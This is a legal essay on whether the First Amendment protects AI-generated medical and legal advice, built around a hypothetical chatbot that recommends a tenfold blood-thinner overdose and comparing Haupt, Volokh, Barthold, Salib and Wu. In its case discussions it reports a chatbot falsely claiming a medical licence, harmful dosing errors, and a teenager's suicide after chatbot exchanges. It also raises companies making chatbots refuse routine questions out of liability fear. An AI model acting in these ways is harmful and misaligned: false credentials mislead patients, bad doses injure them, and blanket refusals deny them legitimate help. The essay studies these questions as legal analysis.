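Haupt wrote about chatbots in *AI-Generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond*, a 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA* with Mason Marks, a law professor at Florida State University. According to a summary in Live Forever Club's *Navigating AI in Healthcare* (2023), they again argued that the legal questions depend on how AI affects relationships between people. Patient-facing AI that replaces a doctor's judgement carries more risk than AI that supports it, and can undermine the patient's trust. AI advice sold or given directly to consumers is the least regulated use and has few legal safeguards. Haupt and Marks wanted doctors to warn patients about it and suggested doctors could press the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against false or misleading AI advice.

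Chun, in *Who's Liable for Bad Medical Advice in the Age of ChatGPT?*, a 2023 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, quotes Haupt on the constitutional difficulty, which is that the First Amendment broadly protects people who "provide erroneous medical advice outside professional relationships". Haupt therefore looks to consumer protection law. The FTC could treat bad AI medical advice as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and the FDA could hold developers responsible if a chatbot makes false medical claims. Haupt and Mason Marks returned to the FTC approach in a second *JAMA* article, *FTC Regulation of AI-Generated Medical Disinformation* (2024).

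Whether the FDA can regulate a chatbot as a medical device depends partly on what the chatbot is for. As Chun explains, federal law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, and in 2023 ChatGPT's responses included a disclaimer that it was not designed to give medical advice. That disclaimer becomes less convincing as a company adds features for medical records and lab results, though a tool that only explains information may still fall outside the definition.

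The FTC route has better support in free-speech law. Advertising is commercial speech, and governments may restrict it when it misleads. Haupt notes in *Pseudoprofessional Advice* that the FTC ordered marketers to stop making baseless claims about COVID-19 treatments. She also cites Post's observation that Oz would face extensive regulation if he used his programme to sell supplements. By the same reasoning, the FTC could act against a company that falsely advertised that its chatbot was as reliable as a doctor. A wrong answer is less clearly commercial speech. If a chatbot miscalculates a dose, its answer doesn't promote the drug, and the company could argue that the answer is the product and not an advertisement for it.

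Chun adds that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts, may not protect OpenAI, because ChatGPT composes its own answers. Without that protection, the company would have to rely more on the First Amendment.

### The fourth case

Suppose the drug-dose example happens outside the clinic. A woman who takes a blood thinner cannot reach her doctor, so she gives a general chatbot her age, weight and latest clotting test result, and asks how much to take tonight. It recommends ten times the accepted dose, and she bleeds after taking it.

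Unlike the clinic's patient in the earlier overdose case, a chatbot user has no doctor or clinic responsible for the advice, so she may have no one to sue for malpractice. The chatbot's company can also compare itself to a publisher, and courts have refused to hold publishers liable even in sympathetic cases, including that of a nursing student who injured herself with a remedy from her textbook.

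The comparison is weakest because the chatbot wrote its answer for her. Justice Byron White addressed this distinction in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about investment newsletters, in a concurring opinion that Haupt and Blocher both cite. Under his standard, professional duties do not arise where there is no "personal nexus between professional and client" and the speaker does not claim to exercise judgement for a particular person whose circumstances he knows. A textbook plainly falls outside the professional relationship, but the chatbot comes much closer to it because it used her test result to calculate a dose for her. If she had asked only for the usual starting dose, the answer would have been more like a page in a reference book.

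Professional relationships can also begin informally. Haupt cites cases in which courts had to decide whether a phone call had created one, including a case about an on-call doctor who diagnosed a patient and specified treatment by phone. The lack of an appointment or a signed form therefore does not rule out a professional relationship.

Users' reliance on the advice supports the same conclusion, and companies have done less over time to discourage it. EMARKETER describes a study that found medical disclaimers in 26% of AI outputs in 2022 and 1% in 2025. The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the drop does not show that chatbots stopped giving that advice. But the drop does make it harder for a company to argue that every user received a clear warning.

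Some chatbots are also presented as professionals. *Generative AI’s healthcare professional role creep* identified more than 1,000 customised health chatbots in OpenAI's public store, and over half used a healthcare professional's title in their name or description. Ten of them accounted for most of the roughly 360,000 recorded conversations, so this is better evidence that developers like such titles than that many patients depend on them. But a user has more reason to expect professional cardiology advice from a chatbot called a cardiologist than from a general chatbot.

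The law could also look at what the system does. William Marks writes that Ian Ayres and Balkin argue for judging AI systems by objective standards that do not require a state of mind, including fiduciary standards where a system performs a fiduciary's function. Under that approach, it would not matter that the chatbot never intended to take the user on as a patient.

The best arguments on the other side come from Haupt's own theory, which does not treat every personal conversation as a professional one. She discusses a doctor who told a friend to treat COVID-19 with zinc and a gallon of diet tonic water, and thinks he would probably owe the friend none of the professional duties, even though the advice was personal. The chatbot's company has less connection to the user than the doctor had to his friend, because nobody there knows that she exists or has agreed to care for her.

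The chatbot also does not clearly meet Haupt's requirement that the speaker belong to a knowledge community, which excluded Psychic Sophie. It can repeat much of what doctors know, which Sophie could not, but it has not trained under them and cannot be called before their board.

A company can add a disclaimer that its chatbot gives no medical advice. Blocher's account suggests that such a disclaimer is evidence of the speaker's role but cannot outweigh everything else the speaker does. For example, a notice in the terms of service means little if the chatbot then tells a named person how many tablets to take.

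A general chatbot probably does not form a professional relationship in Haupt's sense, even when it calculates a dose. But that does not make its answer public discourse, because a private calculation of one woman's dose contributes nothing to the debate among equals that the law protects in that category. A court could hold the company to an ordinary duty of care, or treat the chatbot as a defective product, without treating it as a doctor. The company might reply that the woman accepted the risk by ignoring its warnings, but that is a question of tort law, not the First Amendment.

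In *Misplaced Trust in Artificial Professional Advice*, Haupt (2026) returns to the trust that makes such errors dangerous. Like her earlier work, the paper starts from the gap in knowledge between professional and client. Its title echoes her 2023 article, which called trust in licensed professionals "misplaced" outside the professional-client relationship because their fiduciary duties generally don't extend beyond it.

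### Three disputes over unlicensed advice

Chatbots more closely match Blocher's converse case, practice without a licence, which is the basis of some current disputes. Applying Haupt's theory and *Chiles* to chatbots requires inference.

Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, over a chatbot that claimed to hold a medical licence. This dispute fits Haupt's reasoning best of the three. She treats the licence as the main reason the public relies on a doctor more than on a celebrity, so a false claim to have one encourages the reliance she worries about. In *Pseudoprofessional Advice* she also suggests that the law against unauthorised practice could apply when someone misrepresents their credentials while advising an individual.

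*Chiles* should not be much of an obstacle, because a rule against inventing a licence concerns qualifications, not medical opinions. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is a more difficult precedent, because the Supreme Court protected a man who lied about receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor. Justice Stephen Breyer, concurring, distinguished narrower laws against falsehood, some of which require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims. Showing a false licence to someone seeking treatment is closer to the lies those laws cover than boasting about a medal is. Character.AI's best reply would be that the chatbot was playing a part, as an actor plays a doctor. That argument may succeed if the user was plainly writing a story, but it is much less convincing if she described her own symptoms and asked what to do.

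Another lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. This accusation is broader, because a chatbot might practise medicine without claiming to be a doctor. If Blocher's account of unlicensed practice applies, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that ChatGPT's advice was good. Haupt, who defends licensing for human professionals, would support the purpose of the rule. But while a human can get a licence by studying and passing an exam, a chatbot generally has no licence to apply for. A licensing requirement therefore in effect bans AI from practising unless the state creates a separate route, such as the advance licensing Haupt proposed in 2019 or the kind of waiver Utah has granted.

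*Chiles* leaves the result uncertain. The majority's remarks about qualifications favour licensing, but the Court did not decide whether a state may require a licence for advice that consists only of words. A court could treat the requirement as content-based, since it applies to medical advice but not to gardening advice. It would then have to decide whether Kagan was right to suggest weaker scrutiny for viewpoint-neutral rules. The claim would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if the plaintiff also had to prove, as in a malpractice suit, that the advice caused an injury.

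A New York bill covers chatbot answers in licensed fields generally. On Haupt's theory, much would depend on whether such a law only penalises bad answers or also prevents good ones. The listener's interest in accurate advice is a strong reason to hold a company liable for a tenfold overdose, but a poor reason to stop a chatbot from giving the correct dose, especially to people who have no doctor to ask. Losing good advice would harm the same people who, Haupt says, are harmed by bad public advice.

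*Chiles* complicates the choice between banning all answers about medicine or law and banning only bad ones. A total ban would be content-based but would favour no opinion, so Kagan might treat it leniently. A law against bad answers would restrict less information, but a court applying it would have to prefer some medical views to others, which Jackson pointed out is true of every standard of care. New York would probably do best to let injured users sue for damages if they can prove that the answer was incompetent and caused the injury. The law would then resemble malpractice liability without requiring a professional relationship, though companies could still argue that malpractice liability is constitutional because of that relationship.

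## How Haupt's view compares with other accounts of AI speech

Haupt's argument covers advice within a professional relationship. In 2019 she left open whether AI output in general is protected speech, which is the question most other scholars have taken up. In Evelyn Aswad's outline of the debate, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* (2026), some scholars hold that users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech protect AI output, while others would give it no First Amendment protection. Comparing these scholars with Haupt takes some inference, because they mostly start from the speaker or the listener rather than the relationship between the two.

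### The right to receive information

In *Siri-ously?* (2016), Massaro and Norton asked whether the First Amendment could cover a machine's speech when no human creator can be identified as responsible for it. In a 2017 sequel, *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, they and Margot Kaminski argued that it may, at least for machines that can actually think, and pointed to a "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of free-speech doctrine. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) traces their position to concerns about the value of speech to listeners and the danger of government suppression.

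In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) apply the listener argument to the chatbots people already use. They do not think a program has a self to express, but the Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience, and readers have a protected interest in Aristotle although the dead have no constitutional rights. If a state barred chatbots from criticising the government, citizens would lose arguments that might have persuaded them, and the loss would matter to them even though no human wrote those arguments. They add that people use AI to produce their own speech. Several federal appeals courts protect people's right to record police officers in public because a recording supplies material for later speech, and the same reasoning covers a program that helps someone write.

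In *AI + 1A* (2026), Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, bases an objection to most regulation of developers on the listener's right. He relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that held a bookseller responsible for an obscene book in his shop. A bookseller responsible for every page he sells will stock fewer books, and the public will have less to read. Barthold expects a developer facing bans or vague duties to respond similarly, by making its chatbot refuse more questions.

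Haupt's theory also rests on the listener, but she draws the opposite conclusion about bad advice because she has a different listener in mind. Barthold imagines a citizen who can weigh ideas for herself, and he regards any rule that protects her from an idea as an insult. Haupt is concerned with a patient who asks because she cannot judge the answer. Someone who reads a chatbot's case for a carbon tax can look for the case against it, but a patient who asks how many tablets to take tonight may have no way to check the answer before taking them.

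Barthold's account fits many of the questions people ask about medicine and law, such as what a statute means or which treatments exist. He also values chatbots as a cheap second opinion on what a doctor or lawyer has said, which depends on the user comparing sources. His account fits a request for a dose poorly, because more information helps a listener only if she can sort the good from the bad, and someone who asks for a dose wants that sorting done for her.

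Massaro and Norton are closer to Haupt here than the later writers are. They observed that free-speech theory offers a basis for regulating nonhuman speech as well as protecting it, if the regulation serves human listeners. Volokh and colleagues move slightly toward this position by suggesting that some disclosure rules may be constitutional because they give listeners more information. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), a later essay, Volokh adds that existing First Amendment exceptions, such as defamation, still apply to AI output. A court would still have to decide whether careless dosage advice from an AI falls under one of them.

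### Developers as editors

The other argument for protection concerns the company's own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media company expresses itself when it decides which posts to rank, label or remove. Barthold thinks the same is true of a developer that selects training data, sets a model's objectives and decides what the model will refuse to do. His example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced images of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold thinks they were right to blame it, because the images reflected choices Google had made and could change.

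Volokh and colleagues are less sure whether the First Amendment protects an AI's answers as its developer's speech. They compare a developer to a publisher who founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. But a company influences its speech in many ways, including by hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of them. A developer's staff have usually not written or even seen a given answer. They call the question hard and set it aside because users' rights may be enough to protect the answers.

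The editorial argument is weak when a chatbot recommends an overdose. Google chose settings that reflected some view about how pictures should represent people, but nobody at the chatbot company chose a tenfold dose or would defend it. Even showing editorial choice would not be enough for Barthold, because a doctor chooses every word of her advice more deliberately than any developer does and is still liable if the advice is incompetent. The argument works better against a law that requires a developer to insert a false warning about a drug. Haupt would also object to that law, at least if it applied in a clinic, but to protect the patient rather than the company.

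### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida considered the listener argument in a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

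In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the suit against Character.AI go forward. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, just as a beer vendor had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men barred from buying beer in Oklahoma. But the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It had compared the chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, but Conway found that it had not explained what they had in common. In her concurring opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that case, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at that stage.

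Conway found the argument for dismissal thin and declined to end the case before anyone had produced evidence. She did not hold that AI output is unprotected. Her critics gave the ruling more weight. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called it unfortunate that the answer might be no. On its case page, the free-speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned of "profound implications for free speech". The case later settled, according to Barthold, so Conway never gave a final answer. He lists two other 2025 decisions that relied on Barrett's question, both about social media rather than chatbots. One came from a federal appeals court and the other from a North Carolina court in a suit against TikTok.

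*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the ruling but also argues that the company gave up some of its best arguments by being vague about who had published the words. It describes being "extremely uncomfortable" with invoking the listener's right to receive speech when this listener was allegedly addicted to it. That discomfort is close to Haupt's concern, but her theory would not decide the case, because a chatbot playing a fictional queen conveys no profession's knowledge. Haupt would ask what the speaker owed the listener, rather than whether a human had chosen the words, as Conway did.

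### Salib's case against protection

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib 2024) gives the fullest argument that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a chatbot answers. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI system has no constitutional rights, just as Blackie, a talking cat whose owners once claimed free speech on his behalf, had none. The developer is not the speaker, because it builds a system that can express almost anything and can neither write nor predict particular answers. Salib compares developers to parents, who are not speaking when their children do. The user is not the speaker either, because she asks in order to learn something she did not already think. Corporations have speech rights only on behalf of the people in them, so a company has no speech right in the output if none of those people does.

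*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar point against the listener argument, that hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech, so "intentionality is still key". *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues, by contrast, that denying protection would ignore the human agency of people who communicate through AI systems.

Salib would give AI output some protection. He treats it as speech by someone without rights, which Americans may still have an interest in hearing. His main precedent is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak at Stanford and the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court acknowledged the academics' wish to hear him but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court likewise upheld a rule that let prison officials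 refuse reporters face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. Salib concludes that the state may restrict AI output if it has a genuine and legitimate reason. When a person uses AI as a tool for her own speech, such as to correct her spelling, he would apply a somewhat stricter test.

This approach gives false AI output little protection. Courts normally tolerate some false statements because punishing them could also discourage valuable speech. Salib argues that the Constitution does not require this caution when the speaker has no rights. But he wants regulators to police factual accuracy and leave opinions alone, and he is unsure whether the state could target a particular viewpoint.

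Salib's reading of the precedents is open to doubt. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the addressee's First Amendment rights, and Volokh and colleagues reasonably take the case to protect reading. Salib instead treats it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. In 1974, the Court ruled against the censorship of prisoners' mail. It later said, in a passage that Volokh and colleagues quote, that it had not needed to assess the prisoners' rights because the censorship equally infringed the rights of the people they wrote to. Salib, however, explains the ruling by saying that prisoners keep a right to send letters.

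The cases fit together better when distinguished by what the listener was denied. *Kleindienst* and *Pell* involved meetings with a person, and the government had its own reasons for controlling borders and prisons, whereas *Lamont* and the prison mail case involved texts. A chatbot's answer is a text, so listeners probably have more protection than Salib allows.

Haupt can accept most of what Salib says about speakers, since her rule does not depend on a machine having rights. They disagree about good advice. One example is the statute, discussed earlier, that forbids a clinic's AI system, but not its doctors, to recommend doses in the upper half of the accepted range. A legislature could cite concern about computer error, and that might be enough under Salib's test. Haupt would require the state to leave competent advice alone. Salib wrote mainly to clear the way for laws against AI-assisted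 weapons and cyberattacks, but a test that gives the state room to prevent a pandemic also lets it interfere with sound advice about the dose of a blood thinner.

### Wu and advice as a tool

Tim Wu of Columbia Law School came closest to Haupt's conclusion, six years before she published her main articles on AI. His *Machine Speech* (2013) starts with the car alarm, which runs a program, reaches a kind of decision and sends a message that everyone understands, yet nobody thinks the Constitution protects it. Wu argues that this is because courts tend to withhold protection from communication that mainly performs a task. His examples include businesses that only carry other people's messages, such as couriers, and communications that work as tools, such as contracts, navigational charts and, in his view, driving directions. A speech product, by contrast, presents someone's ideas and is meant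 to influence the audience.

Wu applies this to people as well as software. A doctor's private advice is functional, so she can be liable for a grossly wrong diagnosis, but a book with the same mistake is likely to be protected. He then asks what would happen if an automated adviser caused an injury. His rule of thumb is that a program that mostly works from the user's own data is a tool, while one that conveys its programmer's opinions, such as which restaurants in New York are best, is more like speech.

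A dose recommendation falls between the two because it uses the patient's weight and test results, but also medical knowledge that she did not supply. Wu's broader distinction fits this case better than his rule of thumb. The system does a calculation for her and is not meant to change her view of the world, so he would probably call the answer a tool.

Wu and Haupt therefore agree that a patient can sue over the tenfold overdose, but for different reasons. Wu thinks the First Amendment does not cover the advice, while Haupt thinks it does, with the profession's standard determining what is protected. Her approach is harder to reconcile with the Supreme Court's refusal in *NIFLA* to recognise professional speech as a category, but it gives more protection to a clinic that advises well. Wu would protect such a clinic only when the government's motive is to censor, because he thinks the First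 Amendment then applies to any communication, functional or not. That might protect the clinic from a statute ordering doctors' software to give a false warning about infertility, but it would be less likely to protect it from a clumsy limit on doses that legislators passed because they sincerely distrusted computers.

### A duty of care without a professional

Wu's approach has an advantage outside the clinic, because a tool can be defective whether or not its maker has a professional relationship with the user. He cites several cases in which courts treated a faulty navigational chart as a defective product without discussing the First Amendment. These cases are not strong precedents on free speech, since in at least one of them nobody had raised the issue in the lower court. The mushroom encyclopedia case is more telling. The appeals court distinguished charts from books by comparing a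 chart to a compass. It suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong in the same category as charts.

A chatbot that calculates a dose is closer to the compass, and one that explains how blood thinners work is closer to the encyclopedia.

Barthold rejects this approach. He points out that books and films are products too, and that an upsetting idea does not make them defective. A chatbot exists to produce words, so in his view a "duty of care" over its words is a duty to censor. He also notes that people are not normally liable for another person's suicide unless they had a special or custodial relationship with that person. These are good objections to a suit over the ideas in a chatbot's output, but they are weaker against a suit over an arithmetic error, because correcting the error does not suppress anyone's opinion.

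Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, approaches the problem through negligence law. Her 2023 article *Negligent AI Speech* covers when a duty of care exists. In *AI And Free Speech*, a Hoover Institution podcast, she and Volokh discuss whether people can sue when false information from an AI leads to physical harm. Asking about duty first is sensible, because a company needs a constitutional defence only if tort law would otherwise hold it liable. A duty based on a product's design, or on an invitation to rely on the product, could also protect the home user whom Haupt's theory leaves out.

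In *Constructing AI Speech* (2024), Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones argue that each area of law produces its own picture of AI. The lack of a human speaker with intentions is a puzzle under the First Amendment but no obstacle under consumer protection law, which concerns how businesses treat their customers. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes a similar contrast between AI as a speaker and AI as a product or "manipulative agent". Haupt also makes the answer depend on context, but her claim about the clinic is more specific. She wants the free-speech rule there to follow one existing body of law, the law of the professions.

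Utah has begun to put duties directly on chatbots. As Barthold describes it, a state law requires a chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations to disclose that it is not human, protect users' data and not advertise to them covertly. Barthold asks why a chatbot should follow rules that do not bind a friend who listens to the same troubles. Haupt's work suggests an answer. A friend does not offer the service to the public or keep the records of thousands of strangers, and a therapist who does is bound to confidentiality and loyalty. Utah's law in effect applies part of a therapist's fiduciary duties to chatbots.

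### Bans and lawsuits

Which accounts agree with each other depends on whether the state forbids advice in advance or lets an injured person sue afterwards. The table gives each account's likely answer in both situations. The entries are inferences, since most of these writers did not consider a case like the blood thinner example.

| Account | Does the First Amendment protect sound AI advice from a ban? | Does it block a suit over harmful AI advice? |
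|---|---|---|
| Haupt, within a professional relationship | Yes, though the state may license the adviser | No |
| Volokh and colleagues | Generally yes | Possibly, unless an established exception applies |
| Barthold | Yes | Usually |
| Salib | Only weakly | Probably not |
| Wu | Only if the motive is censorship | No, if the advice works as a tool |

Haupt sides with the defenders of AI speech on bans and with its sceptics on lawsuits. She can hold both positions because her test is the quality of the advice. The other accounts start with whether the output is speech, and either answer tends to give good and bad advice the same legal treatment.

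Barthold's own proposals show how hard it is to avoid judging the quality of advice. He condemns the New York bill on chatbot advice as protectionism that would hurt people too poor to hire a professional, but he would accept a narrower law. It could ban false claims to hold a licence and deception that induces reliance, such as telling a user to skip the doctor and take ivermectin. To apply the ban on deception in that case, a court would have to decide that the medical advice was bad.

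He might also let a state require a notice that lawyers owe their clients a special duty of care and can be sued for mistakes. Yet he cites *NIFLA* for the view that the First Amendment does not distinguish professional speech from other speech. The notice relies on that distinction, which Haupt designed her theory to explain.

His worry about self-censorship applies to lawsuits as well as bans. A company that had to pay for every wrong dose might program its chatbot to refuse all questions about doses. *Smith* supports this worry, since a developer cannot check every answer in advance, just as a bookseller cannot read every book. But the ordinance in that case held the bookseller responsible even if he did not know what was in the book. Liability for negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, for instance by testing the chatbot on common drugs before letting it calculate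 doses. A company that had done so could keep answering, and would have a defence when a rare error got through.
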